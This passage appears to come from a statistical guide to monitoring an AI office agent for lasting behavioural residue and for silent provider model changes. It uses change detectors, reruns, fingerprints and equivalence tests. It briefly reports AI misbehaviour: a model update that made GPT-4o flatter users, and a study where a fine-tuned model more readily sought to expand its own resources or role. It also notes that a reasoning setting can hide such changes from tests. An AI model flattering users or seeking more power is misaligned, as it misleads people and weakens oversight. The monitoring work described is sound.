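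For the office agent, the claim to bet against could be that it still warns at least 80 percent of the time. Let y be 1 if a reply contains the warning and 0 if it does not. A simple bet is

e = 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − y)

Each warning multiplies the evaluator's stake by 0.9, and each missing warning multiplies it by 1.4. If the agent warns exactly 80 percent of the time, the average payoff is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1, so the bet is fair. Nine missing warnings in a row would raise the stake from 1 to above 20. If the share of warnings fell to 45 percent when monitoring began, the alarm would typically sound after about 22 sessions.

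A late change is harder to catch, because the evaluator loses a little money in every stretch without one. After a thousand unchanged sessions, the stake has shrunk so far that the same fall to 45 percent would take about 145 sessions to detect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adapting two classical methods. In the CUSUM version, the stake never starts a round below 1:

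Mₙ = eₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

A threshold of 1,000 then guarantees only that false alarms come at least 1,000 sessions apart on average, and a long enough deployment will have some. In exchange, the fall to 45 percent takes about 50 sessions to detect, no matter when it happens.

Farran keeps the lifetime guarantee by splitting the initial stake among all possible starting dates, with less money for later ones. A bet that starts at session 1,000 has to grow about 20-million-fold to raise the alarm on its own, compared with 20-fold for an undivided stake. If someone can easily inspect the agent after an alarm, occasional false alarms seem acceptable in exchange for faster detection.

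When the grader changed slightly, Li's e-value method detected the change in 97 percent of cases and raised false alarms in 3 percent of unchanged streams. A classical detector that Li calibrated on separate data detected only 8 percent of the changes and raised false alarms in 8 percent of unchanged streams. Farran's e-value method, however, needed 77 observations on average to detect an abrupt change in simulated data, while an established detector called ADWIN needed 27. ADWIN also had fewer false alarms in that test, although it offers no guarantee over an unlimited period.

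E-values partly suit agents because Shin and colleagues' methods handle bounded scores and don't require independent observations. But the no-change claim must hold for every session, given the sessions before it. An agent that has harmless good and bad weeks around an average of 80 percent violates that claim in the bad weeks and could set off the alarm. The baseline is also an estimate. If the true share was always 76 percent, the bet above favors the evaluator from the start and the guarantee doesn't hold. Li allowed for this by testing against a value 0.05 below the measured baseline.

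Pooling different probes can also hide a change completely. In Li's simulations of a mild decline confined to one topic, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately did. But tracking six topics on five scoring scales meant watching 30 series, which raised the threshold from 10 to 300. An evaluator who suspects that a lesson applies only to one Portuguese supplier should therefore watch a few well-chosen groups of probes instead of every possible group.

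### A break that passes for a unit root

Break tests usually assume that a series fluctuates around a stable level between breaks. A series with a unit root has no such level, but the two kinds of series are hard to tell apart. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) proved that if a series fluctuates around a trend with a single break, a standard test cannot reject a unit root, no matter how much data is collected.

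For example, suppose the office agent's true share of warnings is 80 percent for 50 rounds of probes and 45 percent for the next 50, with independent noise of 5 points in each round. The average over all 100 rounds is 62.5 percent. Nearly all scores lie above that average in the first half and below it in the second, so each score seems to predict the next. An evaluator who ignored the break would estimate φ, the carry-over from one round to the next, at about 0.9. That implies a half-life of about seven rounds, although only the new level carries over.

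Perron applied this idea to 14 long American economic series. Earlier work had found evidence of a unit root in 13 of them. When he allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash, he could reject the unit root in 11 of the 14. He also rejected it for postwar national output after allowing for slower growth from 1973. On this reading, most shocks to the economy fade, and only the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil price shock had lasting effects.

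The result depends on treating 1929 and 1973 as outside events whose dates were chosen independently of the data. Zivot and Andrews objected to that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. An economist who picks 1929 already knows what the series looks like around that year, so the choice amounts to a search over dates, and the test needs stricter critical values. When they estimated the date from the data, the evidence against a unit root became weaker for many of the series and stronger for several.

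Perron's assumption that the break date is chosen independently of the data is easy to defend in a planned test of an agent, because the evaluator sets the removal date before seeing any scores. It fails if the evaluator notices a drop in week six and then tests for a break there. It is also doubtful for a memory write, because the agent's behavior can help determine the date, as when the software writes a summary once enough curt replies have accumulated.

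### Dependence, limits and slow change

The F of 23.7 is valid only if the 80 scores are independent. They are probably not, because most of the memory store carries over from one session to the next. A positive correlation of φ between successive scores multiplies F by roughly (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). If φ is 0.5, F falls to about 7.9. If φ is 0.8, it falls to about 2.6, which is too low to indicate a break.

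Analysts can estimate dependence and correct for it, but Casini and Perron warn that the tests can still give wrong results when it is strong. In *Testing Parameter Stability* (2005), O'Reilly and Whelan found that Andrews's critical values performed poorly when explanatory variables were highly persistent or when the variance changed. They recommend a wild bootstrap, which randomly rescales the errors to build artificial series without a break, then compares the real test statistic with those from the artificial series. It performed well in their simulations, including ones with strong dependence on past values. Spacing an agent's probes further apart also helps if the contents of its memory have time to be replaced between them.

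Scores with a floor and a ceiling cause a different error. If the agent gives its warning in 40 of 40 baseline sessions and 37 of 40 follow-up sessions, the baseline has no variation. The Chow test then gives an F of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.08, while an exact test for counts gives a p-value of 0.24. The evaluator should use the exact test for yes-or-no scores near 0% or 100%.

Gradual change is harder to handle because a structural-break test will flag almost any change as a break. In Zivot's simulation with a drifting slope, the largest F statistic was 113, at observation 77, where nothing special had happened. Similarly, if the office agent's share of warnings fell in a straight line over 100 sessions, the best-fitting single break would come near session 50 and account for three-quarters of the variation.

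Agents can easily change little by little. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing moves stored knowledge a little further from the facts each time. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how a coding assistant's persona changes over long sessions. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A break date that fits one model may therefore be wrong for another. Before reporting a break, the evaluator should check whether a sudden step fits the data better than a straight line.

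Sequential methods are also slow to detect gradual change. When the change in Farran's data spread in three stages, the average delay rose from 77 observations to 1,919, and the estimated date usually pointed to the last and strongest stage instead of the beginning. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes alarm limits fixed during an initial period from limits that the monitor keeps updating with recent data. Updated limits suit a system that naturally drifts, but they could adjust to a bad habit that grows slowly, so that the monitor never raises an alarm. An evaluator looking for residue should keep the limits fixed at baseline.

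### Why reruns are better evidence

Even a perfect Chow test only compares one agent before and after, so other changes between the two periods can produce a large F. All 40 follow-up sessions also test only one instance of storage.

Reruns from a snapshot avoid both problems. The evaluator makes 20 copies of the agent as it was before the order, gives the order to ten chosen at random, and withdraws it two weeks later. If all ten then score lower than every other copy, the probability of that split by chance alone is one in 184,756. The calculation treats each copy as a single observation, so it doesn't require independent sessions or a particular distribution of scores. With four copies in each group, the probability of the same split would be one in 70.

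Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should meet a similar standard whenever they blame an agent's behavior on its past. They should restore the agent to a frozen state, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. The change could correct or insert an error, substitute neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to someone else. The paper cites an experiment in which models corrected an identical false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as the model's own thought. For the office agent, the evaluator could test whether "skip caveats" influences the agent more as the manager's words than as the agent's own note.

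*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same principle to single steps. It reruns one step of a failed task many times and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

A restored snapshot can behave differently from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp froze a simulated environment in 24 states and restored five copies of each. In the main check, the copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position of the random number generator that decided which tool calls would fail. Saving it removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout, so an evaluator who checked only those would have missed the fault. Before trusting a comparison, the evaluator should restore an unaltered snapshot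 and check that it behaves like the agent it came from.

Reruns require more agent time, since 20 copies must each do a fortnight of work. A Chow test on 80 probes is a reasonable first check, and it may be the only option if nobody saved a snapshot before the manager gave the order.

### A date is not a cause

If a search through the log places a break on May 12 and the memory store contains a note from that day, the match is only weak evidence that the two are linked when the agent writes notes on most days. If the agent wrote new notes on 85 out of 100 days, a break on a random day would coincide with a note 85 percent of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp encountered the same problem in a set of attacks on agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks but also 84.6 percent of all test cases, so the first figure doesn't show that those responses were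 the weak point.

Xie lists other possible sources of change, including the retrieval system, tools, users and underlying model. A break test on ordinary work cannot tell these apart, and a change in the tasks can distort the test. Hansen points out that the usual critical values assume stable explanatory variables, so a large statistic may reflect a shift to harder invoices even if the agent responds to each kind of invoice as before.

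If the company has daily backups of the memory store, the evaluator can narrow the cause by loading backups into the same model, with the same files and tools, and running the same probes on each. Any difference beyond the noise floor must then come from the store. If the change was sudden and lasting, the evaluator can start with the middle backup and halve the range each time instead of testing every backup. This takes six steps for 64 daily intervals, provided each step includes enough probes to give a clear answer. The records that differ between the last normal backup and the first one that shows the change are the candidates to replace with matched text.

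## How can an evaluator rule out a silent change to the underlying model?

Loading old memory backups into the model is a valid test only if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose the provider updates the office agent's model a week after the manager withdraws the order to act fast, and the new version writes shorter replies that less often include warnings about changed bank details. The evaluator finds a note about decisive answers in the memory store and attributes the change to it, although the agent would have changed even with an empty store.

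### One name, several models

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for changes that materially affect a system's behavior but that the provider does not disclose. The provider might retrain or compress the weights, edit hidden instructions, adjust a safety filter or send requests to a different model. None of the nine providers examined in the paper published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. Five documented a way to request a fixed, dated version, but only two published a list of which dated version each general name currently points to. A general name can stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024.

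An evaluator should request a dated version wherever the provider offers one, but this may not rule out every silent change. OpenAI returns with its replies a code that identifies the configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names over two months and found that none of the names, even the dated ones, always led to a stable configuration. An evaluator can't tell from the codes whether the changes affected replies.

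An unannounced model update can change an agent's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It finished the rollout on a Friday, edited the system prompt on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday. An evaluator who ran probes on Thursday, Saturday and the following Wednesday could have tested three different configurations.

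Providers also change models by accident. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. An evaluator who sent only a few probes in that hour could easily have missed the error.

### A parallel series without memory

An evaluator can run each probe twice at every stage, once with memory and once without. A model update affects both sets of results, but a stored lesson affects only the results with memory. The numbers in this invented example are the percentage of replies that mention the changed bank details.

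| | Baseline | Follow-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 80 | 45 | −35 |
| Without memory | 82 | 70 | −12 |

The part of the change that depends on memory is

(45 − 80) − (70 − 82) = −35 + 12 = −23 points

Economists call this a difference in differences. Here the update accounts for 12 of the 35 lost points and memory for the other 23.

The subtraction can also reveal an effect of memory that a model update hides. If the new model is more careful, the warning rate might rise from 82 to 94 percent without memory but stay at 80 percent with it. A before-and-after comparison of the agent with memory would find no change, even though memory now lowers the warning rate by 12 points more than it did before the update.

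This result is less precise than the simple 35-point drop because it combines the random error of four measurements instead of two. With 200 replies in each cell of the table, its 95 percent margin is about 12 points either way, compared with 9 for the simple drop. These margins account for variation between replies but not for variation in what the agent stores.

The paired calls must differ only in memory, with the same standing instructions, settings, tools and account. The evaluator should send them one right after the other, in random order. Ristea and Mavroudis note that providers may release an update to some users first, or serve different configurations by region or account. A language model used to score the replies can also change silently, so the evaluator should save the baseline replies and have the model score them again at follow-up.

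### When the subtraction misleads

The subtraction works only if an update moves both series by the same number of points, which may not happen because models differ in how strongly they react to retrieved text. OpenAI reported that in some cases user memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. If a new model follows stored preferences more closely, the evaluator will attribute the extra change to memory, even if nothing in the store has changed.

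A provider can also update the memory software, for example by rewriting the heading above retrieved records. The no-memory series never includes that heading, so an evaluator who subtracts that series would count the whole effect of the rewrite as a residue.

Comparing changes in percentage points can also mislead when a rate is near 0 or 100 percent. Suppose the agent warns 98 percent of the time without memory and 80 percent with it, and a model update cuts the odds of a warning by the same factor in both series. If the rate without memory falls from 98 to 95 percent, the rate with memory falls from 80 to 61 percent. An evaluator who subtracts the first drop from the second would wrongly attribute 16 of the 19 lost points to memory. The evaluator can compare log odds as well as percentages, or choose probes on which the two series start at similar rates.

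An evaluator who has kept the baseline store can get a better control by probing the agent with it again on the follow-up date. Suppose the agent now gives warnings in 60 percent of replies, down from 80. The store's contents are the same, so the update must have lowered the rate by 20 points with ordinary memory, not the 12 that the no-memory series suggested. With the follow-up store, the rate is 45 percent, and the remaining 15-point drop comes from changes in the store since baseline. Comparing the follow-up store with that of a twin that did the same work without the order would also remove the effect of ordinary new records. Both comparisons measure the lesson's effect on the new model, which may differ from its effect on the old one.

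### Watching the model from outside

The parallel series takes hundreds of replies per date, so an evaluator cannot run it every hour. Monitors that need fewer replies can detect that a model has changed and roughly when, but not whether the change affects invoices.

The most sensitive of them uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record these values for the likeliest tokens. The values fluctuate even when the model is the same, partly because servers process requests in varying batches. The method therefore averages each token's value over repeated calls in two periods and computes

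S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

It then shuffles the calls between the two periods many times. If S is rarely as large after shuffling, the model has probably changed.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open models in 58 ways each, including further training, deleted weights and random noise. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. It detected a single step of ordinary further training, but a lighter form of training that alters the weights much less was hard to detect. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeating a set of algebra questions, which scored 0.878.

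They also tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. Across ten providers, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. To avoid false alarms, they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so they probably missed smaller updates. They found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a six-week follow-up would have about a one in ten chance of including such a change, although the rate varied widely between providers. None of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes gave details.

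This method needs log probabilities, but only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, which needs only the reply. B3IT looks for inputs on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, then sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum. Adding 0.01 to one tied token's score would raise its probability from 50 to only 50.25 percent at a temperature of 1, but to above 99.99 percent at 0.001. A tiny change in the model can therefore turn an even mixture of two replies into the same reply every time.

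To find these inputs, B3IT sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different replies. It samples each chosen input 50 times as a reference, then checks for changes by sending five of the inputs three times each. One input is not enough, because even if the model hasn't changed, an input with two equally likely replies gives three identical replies a quarter of the time. In tests on altered models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the next best method that used only replies scored 0.88 and cost $67.

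Chauvin and colleagues searched for near-ties on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one on 78 percent of them. They excluded expensive endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the most capable models. In a smaller live test, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

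Behavioral fingerprints use ordinary language instead of specially chosen inputs. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sends a fixed set of prompts in 800 short requests and converts the replies into embeddings. For each prompt, it compares the baseline replies X with the new replies Y using

energy distance = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

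The first term measures how far apart the two sets are, and the others subtract the spread within each. The monitor adds up the distances, calculates a p-value by shuffling, and uses e-values to accumulate evidence over successive fingerprints. In controlled tests, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, one provider confirmed that an alarm had followed a hardware switch after a machine failed.

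Another way to fingerprint a model is to ask it to choose from short lists of options, such as numbers or colors. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking five questions 50 times each usually revealed when one model had replaced another. They designed the method to check resellers against an official service, but an evaluator could also store a fingerprint at baseline and compare later ones with it.

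| Monitor | Needs | Requests and cost | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | One an hour, $0.14 a year | Changes that begin after the first token |
| B3IT | Near-tied inputs and a visible first token | 15 per check, $2.20 a year if hourly | Models that hide their reasoning |
| Stability Monitor | Ordinary replies | 800 per fingerprint | Small changes, for many rounds |
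| Choice questions | Ordinary replies and a stored reference | 250 per check, $0.003 to $0.048 for four models | Changes that leave these choices the same |

If the provider doesn't return log probabilities, B3IT or the choice questions seem the best first choice for the office agent. However, Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could make replies shorter without affecting how they begin, and a method that reads only the first token would miss this. They consider such changes rare, but here an evaluator could mistake shorter replies for the effect of the manager's order.

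### An alarm may not matter

A detector that can detect one step of training will also detect changes that have nothing to do with invoices. In one case, log-probability tracking raised an alarm when only the text of the tokens had changed and not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Miao and colleagues found that a hidden instruction to answer in lowercase triggered an alarm in at least 99 of 100 checks of DeepSeek Flash, although the model had not changed.

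After an alarm, the evaluator should therefore repeat the invoice probes without memory. If warnings appear in 82 percent of 400 replies from before the alarm and 81 percent of 400 from after it, the update probably changed the no-memory share by less than 7 points. The update is then unlikely to explain a 35-point drop, unless it affects runs with memory much more strongly. General benchmarks are a poor substitute for this check. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, compared several model versions and found that tests aimed at specific risks could reveal declines that overall scores missed.

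### A quiet detector may be watching the wrong layer

An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026, none of which affected the API. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug then repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the agent seem "forgetful and repetitive". Later, a new hidden instruction limited most final replies to 100 words.

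A monitor that sent the letter "x" to the API would have detected none of these. The word limit would have been especially misleading in the case of the office agent, because it makes replies curt in the same way as an order to act fast. Probes in fresh sessions would also have missed the bug, because it appeared only after a long pause.

The evaluator should therefore run the no-memory series through the complete agent and send a second series directly to the model through the API. With these runs and the baseline store, the evaluator can locate the change. The table assumes a change in only one place.

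| Model alone | Agent without memory | Agent with baseline store | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The model or the provider's serving software |
| Same | Changed | Changed | The agent's instructions, settings, files or tools |
| Same | Same | Changed | The software that retrieves and presents memory |
| Same | Same | Same | The contents of the follow-up store, if the residue appears only with that store |

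## How much evidence is needed to say that nothing lasting remains?

Suppose the provider has not changed the model, and the operator has deleted the note about decisive answers and everything derived from it. The company wants to know whether it can trust the office agent with invoices again. The evaluator compares the agent with a twin that did the same work but never received the order to act fast. On invoices with plainly changed bank details, the twin omits the warning in 10 of 100 replies and the cleaned agent in 15 of 100.

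The p-value for this difference is about 0.28, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 points fewer omissions to 14 points more. The data are consistent with a full recovery, but also with an agent that omits more than twice as many warnings as its twin. The evaluator could truthfully report no significant residue, and the company could easily take that as better news than it is. With 100 replies from each agent, the test would miss a true rise from 10 to 15 percent about four times in five.

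A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, so a high p-value cannot show that there is no difference. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of research papers mistakenly treat it as if it does.

### Testing for a residue too small to matter

No amount of data can show that a residue is exactly zero, but an evaluator can use an equivalence test to check whether it is smaller than some margin, set at the largest residue that would not matter. In the standard procedure, described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), the evaluator tests two hypotheses: that the residue is at or above the margin, and that it is at or below the margin's negative. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5 percent level, the two agents can be treated as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the residue lies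 entirely between the negative margin and the positive one.

The table shows four possible results with a margin of 5 points. In each, the twin omits 10 percent of warnings.

| Replies per agent | Omitted by cleaned agent | 90% interval for the difference | 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | −1.3 to 3.3 | −1.7 to 3.7 | Any residue is too small to matter |
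| 5,000 | 12% | 1.0 to 3.0 | 0.8 to 3.2 | There is a residue, but it is too small to matter |
| 500 | 20% | 6.3 to 13.7 | 5.6 to 14.4 | There is a residue, and it matters |
| 100 | 15% | −2.7 to 12.7 | −4.1 to 14.1 | Undetermined |

The margin should depend on how much harm an error does. If the company receives 200 such invoices a year, a remaining effect of 5 percentage points means that ten more of them each year get no warning. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also uses a margin of 5 points, because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test at 3 and 7 points to show how much the result depends on the margin.

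The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because any interval fits inside a wide enough margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from its own data, so it treats them only as showing which effects the data exclude. It also warns that residues smaller than such a margin could accumulate if a process repeats. An agent that learns from its own replies repeats that process constantly, so a small residue could grow over a few months.

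Halsey also describes Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect of exactly zero with how well they fit a range of other effects. They suit agents less well, because almost any difference in the stored text will change some replies slightly, and the company needs to know whether that change is small.

### How many replies the tests require

To detect a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of finding it if it exists, the evaluator needs roughly

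n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

replies from each agent. For a rise from 10 to 15 percent, this comes to about 685. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this calculation for model evaluations.

Showing equivalence takes a similar number. If both agents truly omit a share p of warnings, Lakens's formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

or about 617 replies from each agent for a margin of 5 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28. That gives each of the two tests an 80 percent chance of succeeding, but both have to succeed, so the chance of showing equivalence is only about 60 percent.

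The number of replies needed rises quickly if a small residue remains. A true residue of 2 points is only 3 points below the margin, so the evaluator needs about 1,340 replies from each agent.

Giving both agents the same probes can reduce these numbers, because the evaluator can then replace 2p(1 − p) with the share of probes on which the agents differ. If they differ on 8 percent of probes, 274 pairs are enough. If each agent had a 10 percent omission rate and their omissions were unrelated, they would differ on 18 percent of probes, so pairing helps only if the agents tend to fail on the same probes.

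### Replies that share a history

All these numbers assume independent replies, but ten replies from one snapshot all depend on what the agent happened to store during one fortnight.

The intraclass correlation measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clusters, such as fortnights, and it determines how much larger the sample has to be:

design effect = 1 + (replies per cluster − 1) × intraclass correlation

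With ten replies per cluster and a correlation of 0.17, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.17 = 2.53.

| Goal | Independent replies per agent | Replies in clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 10 to 15 percent | 685 | 1,730 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points, if the true residue is zero | 617 | 1,560 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points, if the true residue is 2 points | 1,340 | 3,400 |

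Tallam chose 0.17 as a cautious upper figure for his planned study. In his pilot, where a cluster was ten tasks run with the same random seed, the correlation was only 0.015 to 0.079. But the pilot used three seeds per model, which is too few to estimate the correlation well, and its memory was fixed, so it couldn't measure how much stored notes vary.

Correlations can be much higher in other kinds of cluster, such as repeated answers to one question. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. At 0.5, ten repeats of each question would have a design effect of 5.5. They therefore recommend adding questions rather than repeats. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68 percent lower than 400 runs spread over 10.

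Using the same questions for both agents removes much of this penalty, because a hard question is hard for both. The differences between fortnights remain, and adding probes does not remove them. However many probes each snapshot receives, k fortnights give no more information than k/0.17 independent replies. Ten fortnights therefore give no more than 59 independent replies would, which is enough to show equivalence within about 16 points at best. A margin of 5 points would take at least 105 fortnights for each agent. A company that can run only ten should accept a wider margin or report the result as undetermined.

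### Measuring the noise floor

The evaluator measures the noise floor by making two copies of the agent as it was before the order and giving both the same two weeks of work under normal instructions. Neither copy receives the order, so any difference between them is noise. Probing one snapshot twice takes less effort, but it misses differences in what the copies store.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the less demanding version to check a test of models without memory. Each of 40 model set-ups answered 180 questions about self-interest twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Ten such cases would have shown that the intervals were too narrow.

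One pair of baseline runs shows that noise exists but gives a poor estimate of its size. If the differences between identical runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, 38 percent of pairs will differ by less than 2 points. An evaluator who took such a small difference as the noise floor would mistake many ordinary differences for residue. Several pairs would give a better estimate and would also supply the noise floor missing from Tallam's revert pilot.

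Agents that take many steps can vary more between runs than a single answer would suggest. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two single runs of an unchanged agent could differ by 4. With that much noise, detecting a change of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a change of 1 point takes about 36.

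Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token each time, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They searched different parts of the code, and only one fixed the bug.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this to the way servers group requests. Rounding errors depend on the size and makeup of a group, so a reply can change with the other requests arriving at the same time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds that users often cannot control the hardware settings involved. Kaplan saw the unmodified model's scores vary by up to 3 points between server instances. An evaluator who probes the twin when traffic is light and the cleaned agent when it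 is heavy could therefore measure a difference between servers. Alternating the two agents' probes within the same hour prevents this.

### Changes that the probes never reach

Even if the cleaned agent gives the warning in all of 100 independent replies, it could still omit it in future ones. The chance of no omissions in 100 replies is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5 percent for any omission rate p below about 3 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, gives the rule that after n cases with no event, the upper 95 percent limit on the event rate is 3/n. If the 100 replies came in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.17 within clusters, they would provide only as much information as about 40 independent replies, and the limit would be nearer 8 percent.

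A low overall rate can also hide a severe effect in one situation. Suppose a surviving record makes the agent skip every warning, but only one in a thousand types of request retrieves it. A hundred different probes have about a 10 percent chance of including such a request, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Repeating the same hundred probes thirty times would barely raise the chance of finding the effect, because the same probes tend to retrieve the same records.

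Probes drawn from ordinary work will mostly retrieve the same frequently used memories. Song and Cai (2026) found in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* that, in a simulated environment where a language model chose the actions, the most-used tenth of memories received 43.8 percent of all accesses, while many others were rarely retrieved.

An evaluator with access to the store can instead write a probe for each record added since baseline and check the retrieval log to confirm that the probe retrieved it. If the office agent has added 400 records, 400 targeted probes could cover the store better than thousands of random ones. The evaluator should report the share of new records that at least one probe retrieved, and test the rest by inserting them directly into the agent's context.

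How often a dormant record matters depends on how much the agent is used. At 50 tasks a week, a one-in-a-thousand request arrives about every 20 weeks. If many agents share the store and handle 10,000 tasks a day, it arrives about ten times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts rare failures by measuring how the worst results in a small test worsen as the test gets larger. When it used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method relies on rare failures following a smooth pattern. A record attached to one Portuguese supplier may not affect the other test results, so the method could miss it.

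The agent's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested how often it declined to expand its own resources or role. With reasoning on, its score was 1.2 points lower than that of a model trained only on correct advice, with a 95 percent interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 higher. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 points would have judged the two models equivalent. With reasoning off, its score was 30.4 points lower. The training changed the model's weights rather than its memory, but a stored lesson could stay hidden in the same way. The evaluator should repeat some probes at the lowest reasoning setting the company might use, especially since a provider can lower the default.

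### How long to keep testing

An evaluator should measure follow-up by the number of interactions and memory writes, not by days. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* shows that the type of interaction matters. It scores how much of the retrieved text descends from an old claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieving the claim six times without writing left the score at about 0.4 in all four memory systems tested. When the software saved a new record after each retrieval, the score rose to 0.93. After a correction, the score barely changed over 30 read-only queries, from between 0.66 and 0.68 at the first to between 0.65 and 0.67 at the last.

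Thirty read-only probes of one snapshot all test the agent's state at the same moment, even if the evaluator spreads them over a month. Follow-up has to include ordinary work that the agent can store in memory, and the evaluator has to probe a new snapshot at each stage.

The evaluator should continue testing until every regular memory process, including any weekly summary or monthly cleanup, has run several times and the residue has had time to fade. A residue that starts at 35 points and halves every 100 tasks takes about 280 tasks to fall below 5 points.

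A deleted rule can also reappear when the summary is rewritten. If each rewrite has a 5 percent chance of restoring the rule, following one agent through ten rewrites would detect this 40 percent of the time, and following six copies through ten rewrites each would detect it 95 percent of the time. Running copies in parallel saves time, but ten rewrites per copy cannot reveal a problem that appears only after the thirtieth. The evaluator should therefore state the limits of the conclusion, for example "no residue above 5 points on these probes after 400 tasks and 12 summaries".

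### Errors in the scoring

When a language model judges the replies, its errors usually make a lasting effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the judge flags 70 percent of replies that omit a warning (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80 percent of replies that contain one (its specificity). If the true omission rates are 10 and 15 percent, the judge will report 25 and 27.5 percent on average, shrinking the difference from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

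When a judge understates differences, an evaluator using an ordinary test for a difference is more likely to miss a residue. The problem is worse in an equivalence test, where a true residue of 9 points would look like 4.5 and could pass as harmless. Kaplan's argument that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after holds only when the behavior has not changed. If it has, the judge still understates the change.

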